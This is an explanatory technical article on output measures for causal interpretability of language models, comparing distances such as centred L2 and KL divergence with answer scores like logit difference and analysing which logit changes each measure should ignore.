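# Choosing an output distance for causal interpretability, and the invariances it should respect

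## What is an output measure, and why does causal interpretability need one?

Causal interpretability is the study of neural networks by intervention. A researcher changes one internal part of a trained model, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the part matters for that output. Most of this work concerns language models. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to describe a network's computations as algorithms that people can follow.

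The part under study, called a component, may be an attention head (which moves information from one word position to another), an MLP layer (which processes each position separately), a single neuron, or an edge between two parts. An output measure converts the outputs before and after the intervention into one number. Several output measures are in common use, and they can rank the same components differently.

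### From text to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work in this field, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common names such as "Mary" and "John" are one token each. At every position, the model predicts the next token.

Inside the model, each position carries a vector, which in GPT-2 small has 768 entries. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token and its place in the text. Every layer then adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They also show that the heads within a layer work independently, each adding its own term. Bias terms aside, the vector at the end of the model is therefore a sum:

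final residual stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

A normalisation step called layer norm rescales this vector, and the unembedding matrix then turns it into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own direction in the 768-dimensional space, and its logit grows as the vector extends further in that direction. Layer norm is not quite linear, because it divides by the vector's own size, but if we hold that scale fixed, each component adds a definite amount to each logit.

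Softmax then converts logits into probabilities. Writing z(t) for the logit of token t and p(t) for its probability:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), with the sum running over every token s in the vocabulary

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a widely used interpretability library, gives real values for GPT-2 small. In its example, John and Mary go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model predicts who receives it. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, while "John" has 15.35 and 4.54%. The logit difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" exp(2.74), or about 15, times as likely as "John". The ten most likely tokens together account for nearly 90% of the probability, and the rest is spread over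 some fifty thousand others.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The milk sentence is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), the task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer a behaviour of GPT-2 small. The sentence names two people, then names one of them again as the giver, and the model should name the other as the receiver. The task suits experiments because the right answer is a single token and the sentence contains an obvious wrong one.

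Nanda's *Attribution Patching* applies activation patching to the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the answer is "Mary".

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves every component's activation, meaning the values it outputs.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered prompt. Here "Mary gave the bag to" replaces "John gave the bag to", so the right answer becomes "John".
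3. In the patched run, the model processes the altered prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.
4. The researcher compares the patched output with the corrupted one, then repeats the procedure for each of the other components.

For an almost identical pair of prompts, with "shops" in place of "store", TransformerLens reports the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as +3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one, a gap of 6.54. If patching one head raised the difference from −3.20 to −1.20, it would recover 2.00 of that 6.54, or 31%. Researchers often report this fraction, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), which is 0 when the patch leaves the difference unchanged and 1 when it fully restores the clean difference. It can also be below 0 or above 1.

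The altered prompt limits what the experiment can find. Both of Nanda's prompts should be completed with a name, so a component that only detects that a name should come next does the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes little. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead corrupts prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This removes more information, but it also gives the model inputs unlike any real text.

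Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour back from the logits to 26 heads in seven classes. They used path patching, a variant in which the altered activation reaches only chosen later parts of the model. Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the receiver's name and copy it to the output. Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They use information from duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect the repetition with help from previous token heads. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to the receiver's name but lower its logit. They are the standard example of a negative component, one that lowers the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make confident mistakes less likely.

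### Restoring a component and removing it

The patched run above restores one clean activation inside a corrupted run. An experimenter can also put one corrupted activation into a clean run, which removes the component's usual contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that they test different things. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

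Suppose, for example, that a small circuit needs both component A and component B to produce the right answer. Restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, since B is still corrupted, but removing A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A recovers the answer, and removing A has no effect because B is still intact.

Ablation removes a component's activation by replacing it with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation, also called noising, uses its activation on one altered prompt. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation after finding that zero ablation gave noisy results.

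Removing a component can also understate its role. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. No output measure can correct for this, because the output itself changed very little.

### Why two outputs need a rule

Every version of the experiment returns two vectors of logits, each with 50,257 entries for GPT-2. Their difference has just as many entries. To claim that head 9.9 matters more than head 8.6, a researcher has to reduce each head's vectors to a single number and compare the numbers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in two explicit steps. It subtracts the ablated logits from the clean ones, then measures the size of the difference in a way that reflects how sensitive the predicted distribution is to each change,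 instead of using the vector's raw length.

The choice of output measure partly determines what is being studied. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, observes that "the metric defines the task", just as the altered prompt does. On IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gives the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on its own IOI prompts. These figures can all be correct. The first ignores every token except the two names, while the second falls when the model assigns probability to any other plausible continuation, including "the" and "them".

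The choice of output measure also affects how large a change in behaviour appears. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the receiver's name, the mean logit difference fell by about two thirds, from 3.55 to 1.23, but the mean probability of the right name fell by only about a quarter, from 0.49 to 0.36. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the logit difference barely changed (3.64), but the probability rose to 0.59.

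### Output distances and answer scores

Output measures fall into two families, output distances and answer scores. An output distance, such as L2, mean squared error, cosine distance or KL divergence, compares two whole outputs. It is never negative and has no preferred direction of change. An answer score, such as logit difference, answer probability, answer log-probability or accuracy, measures one or two chosen tokens in a single output, and a higher score means better performance on the task. The effect of an intervention is the change in that score.

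The negative name movers illustrate how answer scores and distances differ. Removing head 10.7's direct contribution raises "Mary" relative to "John". An answer score records this as an improvement, while a distance records a positive number, just as it would for a head whose removal did equal damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where ignoring the direction of the change helps. A proposed circuit that omits the negative heads can outscore the full model on logit difference, which makes the analysis seem more than complete. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model in either direction, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

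A distance can still yield a signed effect if we compare both runs with the same reference output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compute the KL divergence from the clean output to the corrupted output and subtract the divergence from the clean output to the patched one. A positive result means that the patch brought the whole prediction closer to the clean one, but the correct answer may not have become more likely.

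In the table's formulas, z and p are the logits and probabilities before the intervention, z′ and p′ are those after it, V is the vocabulary size, c is the correct token and w is a chosen wrong one. Sums run over all tokens t, and logarithms are natural. The last column applies each formula to an invented vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary" (correct), "John" (wrong) and "the", whose logits go from 4, 1, 1 to 2, 1, 1. For the answer scores, it shows the value after the intervention minus the value before.

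| Measure | Family | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Distance | √( Σ (z′(t) − z(t))² ) | 2.00 |
| Mean squared error | Distance | (1/V) Σ (z′(t) − z(t))² | 1.33 |
| Cosine distance | Distance | 1 − Σ z(t)z′(t) / ( √Σ z(t)² · √Σ z′(t)² ) | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | Distance | Σ p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) ) | 0.28 |
| Logit difference | Answer score | z(c) − z(w) | −2.00 |
| Answer probability | Answer score | p(c) | −0.33 |
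| Answer log-probability | Answer score | log p(c) | −0.46 |
| Accuracy | Answer score | 1 if c has the highest logit, otherwise 0; averaged over prompts | 0 |

The sizes are not comparable across rows because the units differ. Accuracy is the only measure in the example that does not change, because "Mary" is still the top prediction even though its probability drops from 0.91 to 0.58.

### Where researchers have used each measure

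Meng and colleagues (2022) used answer probability to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Across 1,000 factual statements, corrupting the subject lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Later that year, Wang and colleagues reported both answer probability and logit difference for IOI, but relied on logit difference to find and test their circuit. Their headline result, that the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's performance, uses logit difference as the measure of performance.

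By 2023, the choice of measure varied by task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, listed the measures used in the earlier studies they set out to reproduce. These were logit difference for IOI, a difference of probabilities for a task about comparing years, mean squared error for tiny transformers compiled from known programs, and negative log-probability (answer log-probability with the sign reversed) for a task about continuing repeated text. Their own algorithm, ACDC, tries deleting one edge of the network at a time and makes the deletion permanent if KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a set threshold. They judged KL unsuitable for the compiled transformers and used L2 distance instead.

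Logit difference has since become the usual choice for tasks with a clear right and wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda recommended it in 2023, Rai, Zhou and colleagues repeated the advice in their 2024 survey, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, and *MIB* adopted it in 2025. There is less agreement on what to use when a task has no designated answer token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports both KL divergence and squared L2 distance on mean-subtracted logits, because the two can disagree. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses cosine distance, but on the model's final-layer activations rather than its logits. Accuracy remains common for describing how well a model does a task, as in the 2026 audit of GPT-2 small on IOI. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against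 using it to find components, because many heads contribute a little and few change the model's answer on their own.

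## Which changes to the logits leave the prediction unchanged?

Adding the same constant to every logit, called a common shift, is the only change that leaves all the next-token probabilities the same. A measure of how far the prediction has moved must therefore ignore common shifts, but they can change L2, mean squared error and cosine distance on raw logits.

### Why only common shifts are invisible

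Let z and z′ be two logit vectors over a vocabulary of V tokens, with softmax probabilities p and p′.

Suppose z′(t) = z(t) + c for every token t. Then exp(z′(t)) = exp(c) · exp(z(t)). The factor exp(c) multiplies the numerator of softmax and every term of its denominator, so it cancels and p′ = p.

For the converse, suppose that p′ = p. Write Z for the softmax denominator, Σ exp(z(s)), and Z′ for the same sum over z′. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives log p(t) = z(t) − log Z and log p′(t) = z′(t) − log Z′. These are equal, so

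z′(t) − z(t) = log Z′ − log Z

The right-hand side does not depend on t. Every logit has moved by the same amount, which is what a common shift means.

The prediction therefore depends only on the differences between logits, not on their absolute level. In the milk sentence, we can interpret the logit of "Mary" only by comparing it with the logits of other tokens.

Ordinary training doesn't fix the level of the logits either. Language models learn mainly by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, shows that cross-entropy has zero slope in the direction of a common shift, so it doesn't push the logits up or down as a group. Because very large logits cause numerical trouble, some developers add a penalty called z-loss, which grows as log Z moves away from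 a target value. Google used one for PaLM. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that z-loss does not suppress every kind of runaway logit, and proposes centring the output embeddings during training instead. With such methods, the level of the logits may reflect how the model was trained, but two outputs at different levels can still be the same prediction.

A measure of predictive change must give zero when the only change is the same constant added to every logit, and adding such a constant to a real change must not alter the measure's value. KL divergence, answer probability, answer log-probability, logit difference and accuracy all meet these requirements because they depend only on probabilities or on how logits compare with one another. The logit of the correct answer alone does not meet them, and Heimersheim and Nanda call it "somewhat unprincipled"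 for this reason, though they find it tends to work in practice.

### How large the error can be

Suppose an intervention adds 1 to each of GPT-2's 50,257 logits. The prediction stays the same and KL divergence is 0, but mean squared error is 1 and raw L2 distance is √50,257, or about 224.

Adding 1 to the logit of "Mary" alone in the milk sentence raises its probability from 70% to 86%, but the raw L2 distance is only 1. Adding the same constant to every logit gives the same distance when the constant is less than 0.005, even though this leaves every probability unchanged. Mean squared error has the same problem, because dividing by the vocabulary size shrinks both results by the same factor.

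### How a component produces a shift

Write w(t) for token t's row of the unembedding matrix W. If a component adds a vector v to the residual stream, and we hold the layer norm scale fixed as before, the logit of token t changes by the dot product w(t)·v. Let w̄ be the average of all the rows. Then

w(t)·v = w̄·v + (w(t) − w̄)·v

The term w̄·v is the same for every token, so adding it to the logits doesn't change the prediction. Only the remaining term, which averages to zero over the vocabulary, can do that. Whatever a component writes along the mean row w̄ changes the average logit, and raw L2 counts that change in the component's score. Two heads with identical effects on the prediction can therefore get very different scores.

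This matters because the mean row is not close to zero in several common research models. Kim ran seven pretrained models on text from Wikipedia and recorded the average logit, or common offset, at each position. The 99th percentile of the offset's absolute value was 264 for GPT-2, 274 for GPT-2 Medium and 757 for Pythia-160M. The offset is not related to model size in any simple way, since the same figure was 8.5 for GPT-2 Large, 6.8 for Pythia-410M and 2.7 for Pythia-1B.

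These offsets come from unmodified models. An offset that is identical in two runs cancels when we subtract one output from the other, so L2 is affected only by a change in the offset, while cosine distance is affected either way because it doesn't subtract the outputs. The offset varies a great deal between inputs. Kim's figures for the average z-loss penalty imply that GPT-2's typical offset is around 110, but it exceeds 264 on 1% of predictions. Patching replaces activations from one input with those from another, so it probably changes the offset at least some of the time, and a change of 1 adds 224 squared to the squared distance.

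The one direct measurement of how much of a change in the logits is a common shift comes from a different kind of intervention, weight compression. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, compressed the unembedding matrix of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to four bits per weight. They started from several versions of the matrix that give the same predictions before compression, made by subtracting different multiples of the mean row from each row. The common shift made up between almost none and 27.5% of the squared logit error, depending on the version and the compression method. A researcher who uses raw L2 cannot know in advance which end of that range applies.

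### Removing the shift

Let d = z′ − z be the change in the logits. To discard the shift, we can try subtracting every possible constant c from d and keep the smallest distance that results. This means minimising

Σ (d(t) − c)²

The derivative with respect to c is −2 Σ (d(t) − c), which is zero when c equals the mean change, m = (1/V) Σ d(t). The second derivative is 2V, which is positive, so this is the minimum. Subtracting m from every entry of d amounts to multiplying d by the matrix

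P = I − 11ᵀ/V

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of V ones. P is the centring projection. Centred L2 is the length of Pd, and it equals the ordinary L2 distance between the two outputs once each has had its own mean subtracted.

Shifting both outputs by different amounts cannot reduce the distance further, since only the difference between the two shifts affects d. Centred L2 is therefore the smallest L2 distance between any logit vector that yields the first prediction and any that yields the second. All the logit vectors that yield one prediction lie on a straight line in V-dimensional space, because moving along the line adds the same amount to every logit. The lines for different predictions are parallel, and centred L2 is the distance between them. It is zero only when the two predictions are identical and so share a line.

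The shift and the centred part of d are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

(raw L2)² = (centred L2)² + V · m²

With GPT-2's vocabulary, a mean change of 0.1 contributes 22.4 squared to the left-hand side. For the intervention that raised only the "Mary" logit by 1, the mean change is 1/50,257 and the centred L2 distance is 0.99999, so centring barely changes the distance. For the pure shift, centring reduces the L2 distance from 224 to 0.

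Subtracting the largest logit from each output, or the logit of "John", would also cancel a shift. The resulting distance is never smaller than centred L2, and it depends heavily on a single token's logit. Subtracting the mean avoids this dependence because it treats every token alike.

Code has to compute the mean separately for each output vector, because the offset changes with the context and an average over the whole dataset would not remove it. Some models, such as Pythia-160M, have a padded vocabulary, with more logits than tokens. The mean and the sum of squares should cover the same entries; otherwise the result is not the minimum over shifts.

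Statisticians who study proportions call centred L2 the Aitchison distance. It can still disagree with KL divergence. In one of Kadav and colleagues' comparisons, the centred squared error doubled while KL divergence fell by 73%, because most of the extra error was on tokens to which the model gives almost no probability.

### Distances between log-probabilities

Taking the L2 distance between log-probabilities instead of logits also removes the effect of a common shift. Since log p(t) = z(t) − log Z, adding a constant to every logit changes z(t) and log Z by the same amount, so log p(t) stays the same. This distance still differs from centred L2.

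The change in the log-probabilities, ℓ, equals d minus the change in log Z. The change in log Z is the same for every token, so centring removes it and Pℓ = Pd. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, rely on this fact to study commercial models, whose interfaces typically return log-probabilities and not logits. The centred logits can be recovered from the log-probabilities, although the raw logits can't. Centred L2 can therefore be computed for any model whose log-probabilities are available for every token in its vocabulary.

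Applying Pythagoras' theorem to ℓ gives

(log-probability L2)² = (centred L2)² + V · (change in mean log-probability)²

The extra term depends only on the predictions, so it breaks no invariance, but it can dominate the distance. When the logit of "Mary" rises by 1 in the milk sentence, log Z rises by 0.79, so the log-probability of each of the other 50,256 tokens falls by 0.79. Log-probability L2 is then about 177, while centred L2 is 1.00. Nearly all of the 177 comes from counting the same drop once for each of the other tokens, which all lose probability because "Mary" gains it.

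If the logit that rises by 1 belongs to a token with a probability of one in a million, log Z barely changes and log-probability L2 is about 1.00. Centred L2 is also 1.00, which shows a weakness of centred L2, since it gives every token the same weight, however unlikely.

The table returns to the invented vocabulary of "Mary", "John" and "the", with logits 4, 1 and 1 before the intervention.

| Logits afterwards | Probability of "Mary" | Raw L2 | Mean squared error | Log-probability L2 | Centred L2 | KL divergence |
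|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | 0.91 (unchanged) | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 12, 11, 11 | 0.58 | 16.25 | 88.00 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 0.28 |

Raw L2 is 1.73 both for an intervention that leaves the prediction unchanged and for one that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.91 to 0.58. The last three rows all have the same new prediction, but raw L2 varies more than ninefold among them.

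### Centring the unembedding matrix in advance

A researcher can centre the model once instead of centring every output. Subtracting the mean row w̄ from each row of W changes each logit from w(t)·u to w(t)·u − w̄·u, where u is the final vector that W multiplies. The amount subtracted is the same for every token, so the prediction does not change, and the logits average to zero on any input. If the model adds a bias to its logits, the researcher must also subtract the mean of the bias to get this zero average.

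By default, TransformerLens subtracts the unembedding's mean over the vocabulary. The library's *further comments* document includes the single line of code that does this and explains that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. It also describes another centring step that is easy to confuse with this one. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries, so TransformerLens also removes that mean from the weights that write to the stream. This second step applies to the model's internal vectors and does not affect the average logit.

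Centring in advance is also convenient when tracing a logit back to individual components, because each component's contribution to the "Mary" logit then measures how much it raises "Mary" relative to the average token. The answer logit tends to pick up components that raise many logits at once, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend mean-zero logits as a partial remedy. It is only partial because the average is taken over the whole vocabulary, so a component that promotes every name equally will still appear to promote "Mary".

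In Kim's tests, centring the unembedding left GPT-2's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, unchanged at 42.58, consistent with the algebra. The 99th percentile of the offset fell from 264 to 0.000008, and the remainder is rounding error.

### Models that cap their logits

The proof applies to the numbers that enter softmax, and some models transform their logits before that point. Dividing the logits by a temperature is harmless, because a shift of c becomes a shift of c divided by the temperature, which is still equal for all tokens. A soft-cap, however, makes equal shifts unequal. It replaces each logit z with s · tanh(z/s), which keeps every value between −s and s and compresses large logits more than small ones.

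With s = 30, for example, logits of 20 and 10 become 17.5 and 9.6, and the first token is about 2,500 times as likely as the second. Adding 10 to both logits before the cap gives 22.8 and 17.5, which makes the first token only about 210 times as likely. In such a model, a component that raises all the uncapped logits together changes the prediction, and the distance ought to reflect that. The right procedure is to apply the cap in both runs and then centre the results. Centring the final log-probabilities gives the same result and works whether or not the model has a cap.

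Centring the unembedding in advance is a mistake in a model that caps its logits, because it changes the cap's input. Kadav and colleagues had this problem with Gemma 4, the only one of their seven models that needed special treatment. They added the subtracted amount back to every logit just before the cap, and the modified model then matched the original to a KL divergence of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Before using each shifted matrix, they also ran it through the model's actual output path and compared the probabilities with the original ones. This check takes little compute and would catch any software that centres the unembedding of a capped model without restoring the shift.

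## Which other invariances should a measure have, and which depend on the question?

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every probability the same, so it can't change the answer to any question about the model's predictions. Ignoring any other change discards some information. For example, rescaling the logits changes the probabilities, and merging two tokens hides which of them the model gave the higher probability. Whether a measure should ignore such a change depends on what the researcher wants to know.

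An intervention could cause some of these changes, such as rescaling. To test whether a measure is invariant to such a change, we check whether it gives zero when that change is the only one. Splitting or merging tokens redescribes both runs in the same way, so there we check whether the measure's value stays the same.

### Rescaling every logit

Dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax multiplies them all by the same positive number, which keeps the tokens in the same order but changes their probabilities. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't affect the text produced by greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit, but it can change the text produced by sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

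Halving the logits of the invented vocabulary from (4, 1, 1) to (2, 0.5, 0.5) lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.91 to 0.69. KL divergence is 0.14, centred L2 is 1.22, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 1.5. But cosine distance is 0 because the two logit vectors point in the same direction.

Some real components have almost exactly this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how a few neurons in the last MLP layer, known as entropy neurons, make predictions less confident. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix shrinks about a dozen of the 768 residual stream directions almost to nothing, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions. Their output still lengthens the residual stream vector, and the final layer norm divides by the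 vector's size, so all the logits shrink together when an entropy neuron is active.

We would miss this effect if we held the layer norm scale fixed. Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron, once with the scale free to change and once with it fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, ablation changed the model's loss by about the same amount either way. For some entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed most of the effect on the loss.

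In one experiment, researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text to make a 200-token input. Models become very confident when they recognise repeated text. During the repeat, the researchers stopped one neuron, 11.2378, from rising above its average in the first half. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell by up to 70%. The neuron appears to act as a hedge: it slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. A pure rescaling of this size would have a cosine distance of zero, so ranking neurons by cosine distance could put such a neuron at the bottom.

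Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm, replacing division by each vector's own size with division by a constant. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating three entropy neurons lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. In the modified model, ablating them changed neither. The loss in the original model probably changed so little because these neurons hedge predictions, so ablating them lowers the loss on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, and the two effects offset each other in the average. Average answer log-probability, which is the same loss with the sign reversed, can therefore understate these neurons' effect too.

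The effect also appears outside artificially repeated text. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions from a supplied passage. Ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect.

Entropy neurons do more than rescale the logits, however. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". When they ablated the entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, its answer switched from "English" to "Japanese". The experiment used greedy decoding, so rescaling alone could not have caused the switch. Such switches were rare. Of the answers that originally matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched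 to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3% when the researchers ablated random neurons. The rescaling is probably imperfect partly because layer norm adds a learned bias after the division, and this bias does not shrink with everything else.

A measure can ignore scale when the study is about which answer a model ranks first, but not when it is about uncertainty, calibration or sampled text.

Applying a temperature of 2 to both runs halves L2, centred L2 and the effect on logit difference, so the ranking of components stays the same. KL divergence changes by a different factor for each component, so its ranking can change. Results based on KL should therefore state the temperature if it is not 1.

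### Changes that keep the tokens in order

Many changes preserve the order of the tokens, including rescaling and soft-capping. Only measures based on rank are unaffected by all of them. The main examples are accuracy and the rank of the correct answer.

Suppose an intervention changes the invented vocabulary's logits from 4, 1, 1 to 1.1, 1, 1. The probability of "Mary" falls from 0.91 to 0.36, but "Mary" is still the top token, so accuracy doesn't change. If the logit of "Mary" then drops to 0.9, its probability falls by only another 4 percentage points, but accuracy goes from 1 to 0.

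This behaviour is appropriate if the model will run with greedy decoding, or if a test scores only the top answer. It is less suitable for finding components, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn.

### Splitting a token into copies

Vocabularies often contain several tokens for nearly the same text, such as "Mary" with and without a leading space. We can idealise this by replacing one token with k copies that split its probability in a fixed ratio, the same in both runs. This enlarges the vocabulary but adds no information about what the intervention did.

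KL divergence does not change. If copy i receives a share a(i) of the probability, the copies together contribute

Σ a(i) p log( a(i) p / a(i) p′ ) = p log( p / p′ )

because the shares cancel inside the logarithm and add up to 1 outside it.

Centred L2 usually grows. Each copy's logit is the original logit plus log a(i), which is the same in both runs, so every copy changes by the same amount as the original token. The distance counts that change k times. If the token's logit changed by d and the mean change was m, the squared distance increases by

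(d − m)² · V(k − 1) / (V + k − 1)

Because GPT-2's vocabulary is large, the fraction is almost exactly k − 1. Raising the logit of "Mary" by 1 gives a centred L2 of about 1, but if the vocabulary contained four copies of "Mary", raising all four logits by 1 would give about 2. Centred L2 depends on how finely the tokeniser divides the possible continuations, so its values are hard to compare between models with different vocabularies.

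Chentsov's theorem shows how much this invariance rules out. It concerns Riemannian metrics, which assign lengths and angles to very small changes at each point of a space. For a small change δ(t) in each probability p(t), the Fisher metric gives the squared length

Σ δ(t)² / p(t)

*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) states the original theorem, which applies to distributions over finite sets, such as a vocabulary. Up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric on these distributions that is invariant under every sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of an outcome that keeps all the information about which distribution the outcome came from. The original token is a sufficient statistic for its copies, because the probability of each copy given the original token is the same in both runs.

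A short argument shows why splitting leads to this formula:

1. Relabelling the tokens loses no information, so at the uniform distribution over N tokens the metric must treat them all alike. Since changes in probability add up to zero, the squared length there must be c(N) · Σ δ(t)², where c(N) depends only on N.
2. Split every token into k equal copies. Each change δ becomes k changes of δ/k, so the sum of squares falls by a factor of k. The length must stay the same, which requires c(kN) = k · c(N). This holds for every k and N only if c(N) is a constant c times N.
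3. Now take any distribution whose probabilities are fractions n(t)/N. Splitting each token t into n(t) equal copies gives a uniform distribution over N tokens. The squared length is cN · Σ n(t) · (δ(t)/n(t))², which simplifies to c · Σ δ(t)²/p(t).
4. Fractions can approximate any other distribution as closely as we like, so the formula holds for all of them if the metric is continuous.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the theorem to argue that a model's outputs have a natural geometry but its internal activations do not. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, similarly argue that two vectors entering softmax should count as close when they produce similar distributions, and they derive the vectors' geometry from KL divergence.

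The theorem supports KL only for small changes, where KL is proportional to the Fisher metric's squared length. Several other divergences also match the Fisher metric for small changes, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also doesn't cover non-Riemannian distances, such as the Hilbert distance, which equals the largest logit change minus the smallest. Splitting a token into copies leaves this distance unchanged too, because the copies' logits all change by the same amount.

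*Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Hilbert distance because it limits how much probability can move. If the distance is H, no set of tokens can gain or lose more than tanh(H/4) of the total probability. The paper compares two changes to the same 32-outcome prediction, both with a mean of zero and the same centred L2. The change with a Hilbert distance of 4 substantially reshapes the prediction, while the one with a distance of 2 barely alters it.

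A researcher might also have a reason to count every token separately. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the final-layer representations of different models. Two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence even though no linear map brings their representations close together, because they can differ mainly on tokens with almost no probability. A small centred L2 distance between the models' logits guarantees similar representations, so Nielsen and colleagues prefer it to KL for this purpose.

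### Merging tokens

Merging replaces several tokens with one whose probability is the sum of their probabilities. It suits questions about categories, such as whether the model predicts a name of any kind.

KL divergence can only fall or stay the same. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, states in general form. Passing two distributions through the same process, whether random or deterministic, never increases the divergence between them. The loss from merging has an exact formula. If we sort the tokens into groups, then

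KL over all tokens = KL between the group totals + Σ p(G) · (KL within group G)

where p(G) is the reference probability of group G. Merging removes the second term.

In the invented vocabulary, suppose the logits go from 4, 1, 1 to 1, 4, 1, so that "Mary" and "John" swap logits. KL is 2.59. If we merge the two names into one category, KL is 0, because the model is just as likely as before to predict a name. Zero is the right answer for a study of grammar but not for a study of which name the model picks.

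Merging two tokens never increases centred L2 either. The change in the merged token's log-probability lies between the changes in the original tokens' log-probabilities. Its squared distance from the old mean is therefore no larger than the larger of the two squares it replaces, and recalculating the mean can only reduce the total further. But centred L2 does not satisfy the data-processing inequality in general, because splitting a token is also a form of processing and increases it. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) uses Chentsov's result to show that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only quadratic metric that no such processing can increase.

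Merging lets researchers compare models with different tokenisers. Picozzi converted each next-token distribution into a distribution over the first byte of the text that follows. The divergence shrank for every pair, but largely the same contexts led to similar predictions in models with different tokenisers, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

### Restricting the comparison to some tokens

A researcher may want to keep only a few tokens, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. IOI studies often compare only the two names in this way.

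Restricting the comparison to a subset of tokens does not change the logit differences between them. Centred L2 cannot rise, because it sums fewer squares and uses the mean that minimises that sum. KL divergence can rise. By the grouping formula, KL within the subset is at most the full KL divided by the subset's reference probability, so the increase can be large when the subset is unlikely.

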